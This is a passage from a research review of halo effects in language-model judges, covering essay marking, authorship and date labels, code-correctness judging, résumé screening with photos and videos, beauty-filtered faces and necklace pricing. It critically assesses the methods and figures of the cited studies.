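The main data were 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Twelve models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova, marked each essay three times on the five official criteria, each worth up to 200 points. They gave all five marks in one short reply, with no room for reasoning.

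Before adjustment, the average correlation between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. After adjustment, the residual correlations were much lower, averaging 0.26 and ranging from 0.15 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 0.49 (Nova 2 Lite). So much of the raw correlation probably reflects the quality of the essays. Newer versions did not always have less halo, since the older Nova Lite had a residual correlation of only 0.25, lower than that of Nova 2 Lite.

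Halo also differs from generosity. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked essays 189 points out of 1,000 below the human reference marks, while Llama 3.3 70B marked them 30 points above. But Claude had the lower residual correlation, 0.20 against Llama's 0.38. Their total marks correlated about equally well with the human totals (0.53 for Claude and 0.50 for Llama), so a school that used this correlation to choose between them would learn little about their halo or generosity.

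Residuals can still be correlated for reasons other than halo. The model represents each essay's quality with a single number, so if two criteria both concern language, a writer's skill with language can leave correlated residuals on both. Good judgement can also be mistaken for halo. If only one judge correctly sees that an essay misunderstands the question and marks it down on several criteria, that judge's residuals on those criteria will all be negative.

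### Are the models worse than trained raters?

Sunkavalli predicted that the judge models would show more halo than trained human raters, with a residual correlation at least 0.10 higher. The human figures came from two sets of English school essays in ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had marked each essay. The models averaged 0.264 and the human raters 0.148, so the prediction narrowly held. But the models had marked Brazilian essays on different criteria, so Sunkavalli then had eleven of the models mark the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters.

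| Essays | Judge models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the ENEM, people on ASAP | average 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Both on ASAP set 7 | median 0.19, range 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on ASAP set 8 | median 0.37, range 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed. On the same essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

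The human raters' apparent halo rose from at most 0.26 in the first comparison to at least 0.36 in the second, although their marks had not changed. This is probably because the second analysis estimated each essay's quality mostly from the marks of eleven language models. If a person liked an essay more than the models did, that person's residuals would tend to be positive on every criterion, which would look like a halo. With two models and eleven people, the result might have been reversed. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, which seems right. It is safer to conclude that the models' marks share something beyond the essay's estimated quality, by an amount that varies greatly from judge to judge.

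### One call for each criterion

If part of the halo comes from writing the marks one after another, asking for each mark in a separate conversation should reduce it. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper models on 125 of the Brazilian essays. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This supports the idea that earlier marks influence later ones.

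The correlation that remains when each criterion is marked in a separate call could come from the judge's overall impression of the essay, which it can still form in each call, or from a real link between the criteria. A lower correlation also does not prove that the marks are more accurate, because adding random errors to each mark would lower it too. A better test would use essays that are strong on one criterion and weak on another, and check whether the marks from separate calls reflect the difference.

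Separate calls are still a reasonable precaution when a student will see the mark for each criterion, though five calls cost more than one. They may also change how harsh the marks are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found that detailed prompts made judges 28.9 percentage points less lenient when deciding whether answers were accurate, although such design choices rarely affected the judges' own accuracy. A school that splits one prompt into five should therefore compare the new marks with human marks before using them. Averaging repeated marks for the same essay makes the result more stable but does not remove the halo effect or correct the severity.

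### Labels about who wrote a text and when

Correlated marks can only suggest a halo effect, but experiments can test for one by changing a cue while keeping the text the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Each model had to choose the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. A sentence after the two texts gave each an invented label, which attributed it to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or dated it to 1950 or 2025.

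GPT-4o judged each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. When the first ELI5 answer was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, it chose the first answer in 72% of pairs. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 42%, a shift of 30 percentage points. The answer labelled 2025 therefore won 58% of the time when it came second, and 65% of the time across both labellings. It would have won 50% if the label had no effect.

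| Preferred label | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | – | – | – |

All the shifts go in the expected direction, but some are small. With 100 pairs, a net change of five verdicts would not be statistically significant at the 5% level, even if no verdict had changed the other way. The preference for a language model over an unknown source is therefore uncertain in every column. Marioriyad and colleagues rank experts above humans because the expert label had a larger effect against an unknown source, but they did not compare the two labels directly.

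A judge that cannot check every fact might reasonably prefer a scientific explanation labelled 2025 to one labelled 1950, since the older one may be out of date. This could be why dates mattered more for explanations than for stories. It is harder to justify choosing a story because a human wrote it, since the judge can read the whole story and is asked which one is better. Here Gemini's shift of 22 points and GPT-4o's of 16 are the clearest evidence of a halo effect in the experiment.

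None of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels, so reading them would not have revealed any bias. The judges praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, much as the students who disliked the Belgian teacher blamed his accent. The prompt's format put the choice before the reason, so the explanation could not have guided the choice.

A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It found that explanations sometimes mention a label, but that the label can still shift the verdict when they do. On ELI5, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, yet their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points. On LitBench, the same models mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of explanations and shifted by 31 and 29 points.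 Perhaps a date seems a more respectable reason to prefer a scientific explanation than to prefer a story. The largest shift for dates on LitBench was 71 points, from Claude 3 Haiku, which chose the story labelled 2025 about 86% of the time and never mentioned the date in its explanations.

### Comments and padding in code

A program either solves the set problem or doesn't, whereas judging one story better than another is partly a matter of taste. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 beginners' programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong solution to each. They removed all comments from the solutions, then added superficial features that didn't change what the programs did. Six judge models reasoned about each program and decided whether it was correct, without seeing a reference solution.

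The strongest favourable cue was a comment at the top that read "correct code". These are the results for Python:

| Judge | Correct programs accepted, without and with the comment | Wrong programs rejected, without and with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 63.1% → 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 63.5% → 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 80.7% → 65.3% |
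| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 83.5% → 58.1% |

The comment made every judge more likely to accept both correct and incorrect programs. This raised Llama's overall accuracy from about 66% to 71%, because without the comment Llama had rejected half of the correct programs.

A bare claim of correctness is a crude form of the persuasive wording that other experiments add to answers. Comments about the author are closer to a prestige halo. A comment implying that an expert had written the program changed most results by only a few points, while one implying that the author was a beginner lowered acceptance in 95% of cases. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged Python programs, the beginner comment reduced the share of correct programs accepted from 64.2% to 53.2%. Signs of inexperience seem to have lowered acceptance more than signs of expertise raised it. The programs came from a contest for beginners,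 which might have given a judge some reason to discount the expert comment, but the judge could assess correctness from the code itself.

Comments that described the wrong task had the largest unfavourable effect, cutting GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. A comment that contradicts the code is a real reason for suspicion, so this isn't a clean example of an impression spreading from one quality to another. The larger model in each family shifted more on average, by 20.8 points for GPT-4o compared with 16.1 for GPT-4o mini, and by 19.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B compared with 11.7 for the 8B version.

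Replacing sensible variable names with 24 random letters usually made judges more willing to accept a program. In further tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, random single-letter names made the judge stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. But meaningless names also make a program harder to follow, and a judge that fails to find a mistake may accept the program by default. Testing long, meaningful names would help distinguish these explanations.

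Padding had a similar effect. Moon and colleagues inserted working functions that the program never used. Adding one function had no consistent effect across the judges, but adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. The programs with eight added functions were more than five times as long as the originals, so Gemini may have been responding to their length rather than to any appearance of effort or skill.

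Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding helped only partly. For Gemini on Python, the average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The new prompt reduced the effect of misleading comments most, but the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points. Accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to about 66.8%. Running the tests, where possible, is a better safeguard because comments don't affect what a program does.

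## Job applications with irrelevant hobbies, photographs and videos

Job applicants take longer to test than programs, so a model that screens applications has to infer competence from a short document, and it may fill the gaps with an impression formed from other details. *Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by adding hobbies, photographs and short videos to otherwise identical applications.

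The jobs were interface designer, backend developer and regulatory affairs specialist at an invented transport start-up. GPT-4o wrote résumés of low and medium quality for each job. None were excellent, because an outstanding applicant would have left the models little to decide. The weaker designer, for example, has a sociology degree and interned at a print shop for six months.

Each model read the job description and the résumé, then gave ten ratings from 1 to 5, so the total could range from 10 to 50. Two ratings were for education, two for experience, three for skills, and one each for collaboration, communication and cultural fit. The model then had to explain its ratings. In the control condition, it received no hobby, photograph or video.

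### Twenty hobbies

GPT-4o also wrote ten texts about each of 20 hobbies, from rock climbing to jigsaw puzzles. Each text was eight to ten sentences long and written in the applicant's voice. Kim and colleagues told the model to portray "a driven, high-achieving candidate" without mentioning teamwork or professional skills. They then had a language model score the texts for hints about the qualities being rated, rejected those with more than slight hints, and read the rest themselves.

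For seven of the eight models, no hobby changed the average total by more than 1.22 points. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose total fell for every hobby, by 0.72 points for water sports, 3.10 for singing and 4.68 for baking. The baking texts therefore lowered each rating by almost half a point. This is a reverse halo, since GPT-4o had written those texts to impress. The larger Llama 3.1 70B gave slightly higher totals for every hobby.

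The hobbies were somewhat relevant. Someone who has trained for years may well be persistent, and one of the ratings was for problem-solving and adaptability. The ban on teamwork could also have hurt the applicant, because ten sentences about solitary triumphs might reasonably lower a rating for collaboration. But neither point explains why mentioning baking lowered each of Llama 3.1 8B's education ratings by 0.45 points, when the applicant's degree had not changed.

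A hobby can also suggest an applicant's sex or ethnicity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) uses languages, hobbies and activities as markers of both in anonymised résumés, and its markers for a Tamil woman include sewing and South Indian cooking. Kim and colleagues had removed names from their résumés, so a model might have taken baking as a sign that the applicant was a woman, and part of the fall could be sex discrimination. Adding the same baking text to résumés with men's and women's names would help to separate sex discrimination from the effect of the hobby itself.

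### The same face in 25 settings

To vary the setting of the photographs without changing the face, Kim and colleagues used ConsiStory, a method for keeping a person's features the same across generated images. They made 20 images in each of 25 settings for each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women), 3,000 in total. The settings included formal portraits, work, casual scenes and hobbies.

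The generator did not always preserve the face, so GPT-4o checked features such as wrinkles, nose width and the slant of the eyes. It rejected any face that it did not rate as superior overall. This kept facial attractiveness, which can itself produce a halo effect, roughly constant. Clothes and posture still changed with the setting. The people in the professional portraits wore formal clothes, which may contribute as much as the setting to a higher rating for a portrait in an office lobby.

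The table gives the average change in the total compared with the résumé alone. Each figure averages five settings.

| Model | Professional portrait | At work | Casual | Outdoor hobby | Indoor hobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | +4.57 | +4.40 | +4.54 | +3.72 | +4.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | +2.29 | +1.93 | +1.38 | +0.97 | +0.71 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | +1.76 | +1.79 | +1.54 | +1.80 | +2.33 |
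| Qwen2-VL 72B | +1.73 | +2.17 | +1.67 | +1.25 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +1.50 | +1.33 | +0.45 | +0.28 | +0.13 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | +0.57 | +0.88 | +0.41 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | −0.72 | −0.68 | −0.67 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −0.97 | +0.71 | +1.12 | +1.46 | +1.21 |

LLaVA-OneVision 72B showed the largest single shift, adding 5.70 points for a portrait on a rooftop. It also added 5.03 points when the person stood in front of a plain wall, and at least 3.46 in every setting, so most of its shift seems to come from having a photograph at all. InternVL2.5 26B deducted between 0.58 and 0.79 points whatever the photograph showed, which also suggests that the setting hardly mattered.

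GPT-4o's scores are better evidence that the setting itself can matter. Its totals were about 1.4 points higher with a professional portrait than with a picture of an indoor hobby, and both applications had a photograph. GPT-4o mini showed a similar difference, but Qwen2-VL 7B lowered its totals for professional portraits and raised them for outdoor hobbies.

A control condition with an uninformative image, such as an empty room, would have shown how much the models respond to any picture. The hobby texts need a similar control. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tests whether the judging procedure itself creates a preference by comparing résumés that have an "Additional Information" block with the same résumés without it. Another solution is to give every applicant the same kind of cue. Kim, Yoo and colleagues do this in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* by combining identical recordings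 of native speakers with different visual personas.

### Five seconds of silent video

Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make 120 silent five-second clips of a white man in a remote job interview, sitting in a café, a house or an office. Seven models rated the same résumés with and without a clip.

| Model | Café | House | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +2.18 | +1.95 | +2.49 |
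| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.37 | +0.90 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | +0.59 | +0.91 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | +0.52 | +0.23 | +0.37 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +0.36 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | +0.29 | −0.41 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | −0.60 | −1.04 | −0.30 |

GPT-4o mini added about two points whichever room the clip showed, and its best and worst rooms differed by only about half a point, so the presence of the clip again mattered more than its background. GPT-4o mini also raised its ratings for collaboration, communication and cultural fit by an average of 0.24 to 0.37 points each, although the man could not be heard.

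### Which ratings moved

One would expect irrelevant cues to affect education ratings least, because the résumé states the applicant's degree, while a model has to guess how well the applicant works with others. GPT-4o's ratings fit this expectation. Photographs moved its average education rating by no more than 0.11 points in either direction, but raised its skills ratings by up to 0.29 and its ratings for collaboration, communication and cultural fit by up to 0.32.

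LLaVA-OneVision 72B is an exception. The rooftop portrait raised its education ratings by 0.77 points each, more than any other group of ratings. Over all 25 settings, the average rise was 0.47 for education, 0.46 for skills, 0.45 for experience and 0.36 for the three personal ratings. This nearly uniform rise is the clearest halo effect in the experiment, because a photograph might show an employer something about how applicants present themselves but has no bearing on how rigorous their coursework was.

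InternVL2.5 26B also changed its education ratings more than its other ratings, but it lowered them. Among the text models, Falcon 3 10B raised its education ratings by 0.24 points for applicants whose hobby was reading. This inference is at least understandable, since people who read a lot may be more studious.

### Measuring how far an explanation strays

Kim and colleagues counted a shift as a halo effect only if they found evidence in the models' explanations for their ratings that irrelevant information had caused it.

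They split each explanation into clauses and used a program called SBERT to turn every clause, and every part of the résumé, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists is close to 1 when the texts are similar in meaning and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For each clause, Kim and colleagues took the highest similarity to any part of the résumé, here called s, and calculated:

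irrelevance score = average of (1 − s)² over all the clauses

Suppose that an explanation has three clauses. The first, that the applicant has used the design program Figma, is also in the résumé and has a similarity of 0.8. The second, that the applicant's experience is limited, has a similarity of 0.5, and the third, that the applicant seems confident, has a similarity of 0.2. The squared differences from 1 are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, and the irrelevance score is their mean, 0.31. A score of 0 would mean that every clause matched some part of the résumé perfectly.

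This score measures distance from the résumé, not reliance on the hobby or photograph. If the model writes that the résumé doesn't mention the cloud experience the job requires, that clause may raise the irrelevance score even though it is a good reason for a low rating. Comparing the clauses with the job description as well would have reduced this problem.

### From a shift to a halo

Kim and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each shift in the total rating passed through the irrelevance score.

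The analysis starts with the total effect, T, which is the change in the rating when the cue is present. It then estimates a, the change in the irrelevance score when the cue is present, and b, the change in the rating for each unit of irrelevance, with the presence of the cue held constant. Multiplying a by b gives the indirect effect, the part of the shift that passes through the irrelevance score. The direct effect, c, is whatever remains:

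T = a × b + c

For example, a photograph might raise the total rating by 2 points and the irrelevance score by 0.05. If a one-unit rise in the irrelevance score goes with a 30-point rise in the total rating, the indirect effect is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points and the direct effect is the remaining 0.5 points.

Kim and colleagues counted a halo effect only if the total and indirect effects were statistically significant and the direct effect was not. They call this complete mediation. If the remaining 0.5 points in the example were significant, the mediation would be partial, and they would not count the photograph's effect as a halo effect.

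By this rule, they found a halo or reverse halo in 12 of the 160 combinations of model and hobby, eight of them from Llama 3.1 8B. The photographs produced 64 out of 200 and the videos 12 out of 21. Different sets of models rated the texts and the photographs, which complicates the comparison, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini rated both. The largest shift in GPT-4o mini's total was 0.29 points for a hobby and 2.57 for a photograph. For GPT-4o, the largest shifts were 0.99 for a hobby and 1.93 for a photograph. This supports the conclusion that photographs had more influence than hobbies.

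### Large shifts that do not count

The rule for complete mediation excludes some of the largest shifts. It excludes the 4.19-point rise in LLaVA-OneVision 72B's total from a portrait in a lobby, but counts the 0.47-point rise in InternVL2.5 8B's from a portrait in an office. Kim and colleagues don't report which part of the test each excluded shift failed. Any direct effect that remained would still have come from a photograph that was no evidence of competence, so it would be part of the halo effect under the usual definition.

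The rule also depends awkwardly on the amount of data. A direct effect can be non-significant because it is close to zero or because the experiment is too small to detect it. More evaluations would make small direct effects easier to detect, so some results would stop counting as halo effects even though the models' behaviour had not changed.

A more basic problem is that the mediator comes from the model's own explanation. The experiments with invented author and date labels showed that a cue can change a verdict without appearing in the reasons given for it. If a portrait made a model's verdict more favourable but the explanation discussed only the résumé, the irrelevance score would be low and the analysis would probably miss the halo effect.

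The questionnaire also puts the explanation last, as the prompt in the label experiments did, so the ratings may have affected the explanation rather than the reverse. A model that has just given high marks to a thin résumé may need to go beyond the résumé to justify them. Mediation analysis cannot detect this reversal, because it assumes that the mediator comes before the outcome.

The simple shifts are therefore better evidence than the mediation results, since they come from a controlled change to the application. Their main weakness is the lack of a neutral text or picture for comparison.

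There are also discrepancies between the text of *Blinded by Context* and its figures, which mark each case of complete mediation with an asterisk.

| Statement in the text | Asterisks in the figures |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B showed complete mediation for all 20 hobbies | 3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B showed halo effects in 8 photograph settings | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini showed no halo effects with photographs | 1, for a picture of someone giving a presentation |
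| Videos consistently left education ratings unaffected | 9 out of 21 |

The first discrepancy may come from a mix-up with the experience ratings, where Llama 3.1 70B has asterisks for 18 of the 20 hobbies. The last one matters more because it weakens the claim that education ratings resist irrelevant cues. With the videos, the experience ratings had the fewest asterisks, with three.

The results by race and sex have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues report that LLaVA-OneVision 7B rated white men about 0.8 points higher than white women. In the same breakdown, InternVL2.5 8B lowered its ratings for all six groups in every setting, but the combined results show that it raised them in most settings. An average can't be positive if every group in it is negative, so the two sets of figures must use different baselines or different data. The gap between white men and white women could still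 be real, since their ratings presumably share a baseline, but it needs checking.

### Tests on newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and hiring bias can change considerably between model generations. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent pairs of résumés to 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the frontier models of early 2026, and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed. Names that suggest a race are a different cue from a hobby or a rooftop, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that current models behave like GPT-4o.

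Some recent hiring tests change applicants' qualifications instead of adding an irrelevant cue. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests four open-weight models this way, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. Such a test can show whether a model detects that a required skill is missing, but not whether a pleasant photograph would make up for it.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed how résumés presented the same qualifications. They created 102 applicants for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five forms, including a wordier one, one with more polished prose and one with the jumbled layout that can result when software extracts text from a file. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had marked down the bakers, put the better applicant first in 78.1% of the pairs where one was better. But changing the form of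 both résumés altered its decision in 29.6% of comparisons, and Mistral 7B's in 41.4%.

Not all of these changes were reversals, because Chen and Xiao also count a tie that becomes a narrow lead, and a fifth of their original pairs were equally qualified applicants. The figures also don't show whether polished prose tends to raise a rating, as a halo effect would require, or only makes it less predictable. The models were small and mostly from 2024, although the paper is more recent.

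*PopResume* (2026) compares the scores language models give to images of résumés with and without a synthetic photograph of the applicant. In 8 of 20 comparisons, adding the photograph noticeably increased the direct effect of demographic attributes on the score. A photograph can therefore do harm by making the applicant's race or sex easier to see, even if its setting creates no favourable impression.

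The newest models tested on a task like that of Kim and colleagues appear in *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An image editor made each of 100 synthetic pictures of people more appealing without changing who the person was. The models then chose between pictures of job candidates, and saw each pair in both orders. The experiment also covered products, houses and hotels. Across all four tasks, one round of editing raised the probability that a model would choose a picture by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and further rounds guided by a model's feedback often raised it again.

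The edits that emerged for the job candidates included professional settings and formal business clothes. This resembles GPT-4o's preference for professional portraits and suggests that newer models still respond to such settings. It does not show that they would let the setting outweigh a résumé, because the models had only the pictures and the instructions, and so had to choose between candidates on appearance. In the same study, 154 people also preferred the edited pictures across the four tasks.

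As a remedy, Cherep and colleagues tried using an image editor to even out the irrelevant features of both pictures before the model chose. Three passes reduced the advantage of the edited pictures but did not remove it, and the models' choices became more likely to change with the order of the pictures. For hiring, removing the photographs before the model receives the application would be simpler, since none of the three jobs at the invented start-up required one.

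## Attractive faces and formal clothing in photographs

In the hiring experiments, Kim and colleagues kept the applicants' faces about equally attractive and changed the setting. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) kept the clothes and background the same and used a beauty filter to make each face more attractive.

### The same face with a beauty filter

The photographs showed 462 men and women of various ages and races, all in identical clothing, with neutral expressions and plain backgrounds. A filter from a popular selfie app produced a second version of each, making 924 images. In an earlier study, people had rated 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive.

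Gulati and colleagues showed seven open models (4 to 13 billion parameters) one image at a time and had them choose between two descriptions of the person. A typical prompt asked for a best estimate of whether the person was confident or insecure, and allowed no other answer. The 91 choices covered jobs, circumstances and character. The halo test used the 33 that paired a good trait with a bad one, such as trustworthy and untrustworthy. The researchers posed each choice in four orderings, with three random seeds per ordering. An image's score was the share of these 12 answers that named the good trait.

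To find out whether the filter had changed the scores, they used the Kruskal–Wallis test. It puts all the images in order of score, replaces each score with its rank, and compares the ranks of the original and filtered images:

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × (R₁² / n₁ + R₂² / n₂) − 3(N + 1)

N is the total number of images, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original and filtered images, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of their ranks. Suppose three original images score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 and their filtered versions score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The originals have ranks 1, 2 and 3, so R₁ is 6, and the filtered images have ranks 4, 5 and 6, so R₂ is 15. H is then 12/42 × (36/3 + 225/3) − 21, or about 3.9. If the two rank sums were equal, H would be 0.

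Gulati and colleagues counted a difference only if it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, which requires an H above about 6.6. They used a test meant for unrelated sets of images, although both sets show the same people. Comparing each face with its own filtered version would probably have detected more small shifts, so their choice of test is unlikely to have exaggerated the number of halo effects.

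The table gives the number of trait pairs, out of 33, for which the filter significantly raised the score. It also shows how often each model chose "confident" over "insecure" and "trustworthy" over "untrustworthy", without and with the filter.

| Model | Pairs with a halo | Confident | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 33 | 42% → 82% | 67% → 87% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 32 | 39% → 84% | 76% → 93% |
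| Gemma 3 4B | 31 | 39% → 69% | 48% → 79% |
| Molmo 7B | 30 | 54% → 81% | 66% → 76% |
| Phi 3.5 | 28 | 43% → 90% | 46% → 61% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 28 | 57% → 87% | 72% → 80% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 28 | 40% → 69% | 64% → 78% |

The abstract of *Beauty and the Bias* reports a halo effect in 94.8% of the relevant cases, but the body of the paper gives 92.6%. Even the lower figure includes four cases in which the filter reduced the score. Without them, 210 of the 231 combinations of model and trait pair (90.9%) show a halo effect.

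Three of the four reversals came from DeepSeek-VL2, which was slightly less likely to call the filtered faces obedient, peaceful or honest. The fourth came from Qwen2-VL, which was slightly less likely to call them peaceful. None was larger than four percentage points. In several other cases, the score was already close to its maximum without the filter. Phi 3.5, for example, called nearly everyone calm with or without it.

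### How much the filter changed

A count of significant results gives large and tiny shifts equal weight. Phi 3.5 chose "thoughtful" over "rushed" for 97% of the original images and 99% of the filtered ones, and this counts as a halo, as does its 47-point rise for "confident". Averaged over the seven models, the filter raised the score by 35 points for "confident", 16 for "trustworthy" and only 4 for "honest". "Honest" and "trustworthy" mean nearly the same thing, so the difference may come from the alternatives, since "honest" was paired with "sleazy" and "trustworthy" with "untrustworthy". Only Pixtral rated the filtered faces as more obedient. The effect is therefore more selective than a general impression that raises every rating equally.

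The count of 210 also depends on which traits the experiment included. Gulati and colleagues chose some of the words because they were closely associated with terms such as "beautiful" and "ugly", to find the traits most likely to show a bias. A random selection of traits might have produced fewer halo effects. None of the 33 pairs tested intelligence, although the abstract gives it as an example. The word "intelligent" appeared only as an alternative to "possessive", in a choice that was not part of the halo test.

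Some of the shifts may be reasonable readings of the image. A filter that smooths the skin might make someone look neater or happier, and "neat" and "happy" were both among the good traits. If attractive people really are more confident on average (a true halo), a somewhat higher confidence score could also be a reasonable best estimate. A 31-point rise in how often Gemma 3 called the same person trustworthy is much harder to defend. However, the models had to choose, so these figures don't show how often they would make such judgements unprompted.

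Gulati and colleagues note that beauty filters also make people look younger, so apparent youth could account for part of the effect. Researchers could use the human ratings to check this. If attractiveness is responsible, the scores should rise most for the faces that people thought the filter had improved most.

### Women, age and race

In all seven models, the filter affected judgements of women more than judgements of men. The models may give more weight to women's looks, or the filter may have improved women's faces more. PsyPost's *Filtered faces, filtered judgments*, which covers the earlier human study, reports that people rated the images of women as more attractive both before and after filtering. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require comparing the models' shifts for men and women whose attractiveness had risen by the same amount.

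The effect also tended to be stronger for middle-aged people than for older people, and weaker for Asian and Black people than for other groups, though these patterns varied more between models.

The filter also changed other biases. In five of the seven models, filtering the faces increased the differences between judgements of men and women. Some of these differences were already large. Across both versions of the images, Pixtral chose "aircraft pilot" over "flight attendant" for 77% of the men and 6% of the women. Differences by race shrank in three models, and differences by age shrank in one. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters make faces of different races look more alike, which would make race harder for a model to detect.

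### Commercial models and image generators

Gulati and colleagues could not send the photographs to commercial models because the licences did not allow it. Other researchers have tested such models, with less control over the faces. Kramer (2025) showed ChatGPT pairs of faces and found that its judgements of attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness resembled those of people, including an attractiveness halo. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* that some of these results come from faces at the extremes of each trait, which are the easiest to tell apart. Faces of different people also differ in more than attractiveness. *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect*, a conference poster by Yonemitsu and Imano (2026), reports higher ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness and sociability for attractive faces, but its abstract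 does not name the models.

Grandas and colleagues compared ratings of 102 photographs by Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok with those of 2,513 people. The models ranked the faces in much the same order as people did but gave higher ratings overall. The higher ratings reflect generous scoring rather than a halo effect, because the models were rating attractiveness itself. The agreement on order is more relevant to halo effects, since a model must be able to distinguish attractive faces from plain ones before attractiveness can influence its other judgements. The study is a preprint from a company that sells beauty advice.

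*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that people comparing computer-generated pictures ranked those with more attractive faces higher, and that the models developers use to imitate human choices did the same. This fits the hypothesis that preference training passes on human halo effects. Beauty is a good reason to rank a picture higher if the question is simply which one someone prefers, but it leads to error when the ranking is supposed to measure something else, such as realism or how well the picture follows the instructions.

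### One necklace in four photographs

A photograph of a person can also affect the judgement of an object. For *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) bought a chunky gold-coloured chain necklace from the online shop Temu for $2.43 and photographed it in four ways. In the formal photograph, Lee wore it with a tailored blazer in front of a wood-panelled wall. The others showed it at a party under club lighting, in a recycling yard with a flannel shirt and a backwards cap, and lying flat with nobody in the picture.

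In July 2026, Lee asked several models to estimate the price, with about ten separate conversations for each model and photograph. Four models gave enough prices to compare. GPT-4o gave no price in 79% of its conversations about the images. A few estimates were very high, so Lee used geometric means. The geometric mean of ten prices is the tenth root of their product, and a single very high guess affects it less than it would an ordinary average.

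The table gives each model's price for the necklace lying flat, then its prices for the other photographs as multiples of that price.

| Model | Lying flat | Formal | Party | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $18.90 | 3.30 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 | $31.00 | 1.96 | 4.15 | 1.47 |
| Grok 4.5 | $33.10 | 1.87 | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| Kimi K3 | $45.50 | 2.28 | 1.09 | 0.64 |

Claude priced the necklace at about $62 in the formal photograph. Its price in the yard photograph was about $19, almost the same as when the necklace lay flat. All four models priced the necklace higher in the formal photograph than when it lay flat. GPT-5.6 gave its highest price, $128.50, in the party photograph. Kimi cut its price by more than a third in the yard photograph. Grok raised its price in all three photographs with a person. The difference between its formal and yard prices could easily be due to chance,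 so the increase may have more to do with the presence of a wearer than with the clothes.

The 95% confidence interval for Claude's ratio of 3.30 runs from 2.90 to 3.78, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The interval covers only the variation in Claude's answers to these two photographs. Ten conversations about one blazer don't show how the model would respond to another blazer, another wearer or a more expensive necklace. The photographs also differ in background, lighting and pose, so the experiment can't show that the clothes caused the shift. Lee did not register the analysis in advance or adjust for the number of comparisons, which matters most for the smaller differences.

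### The effect of the setting and the starting price

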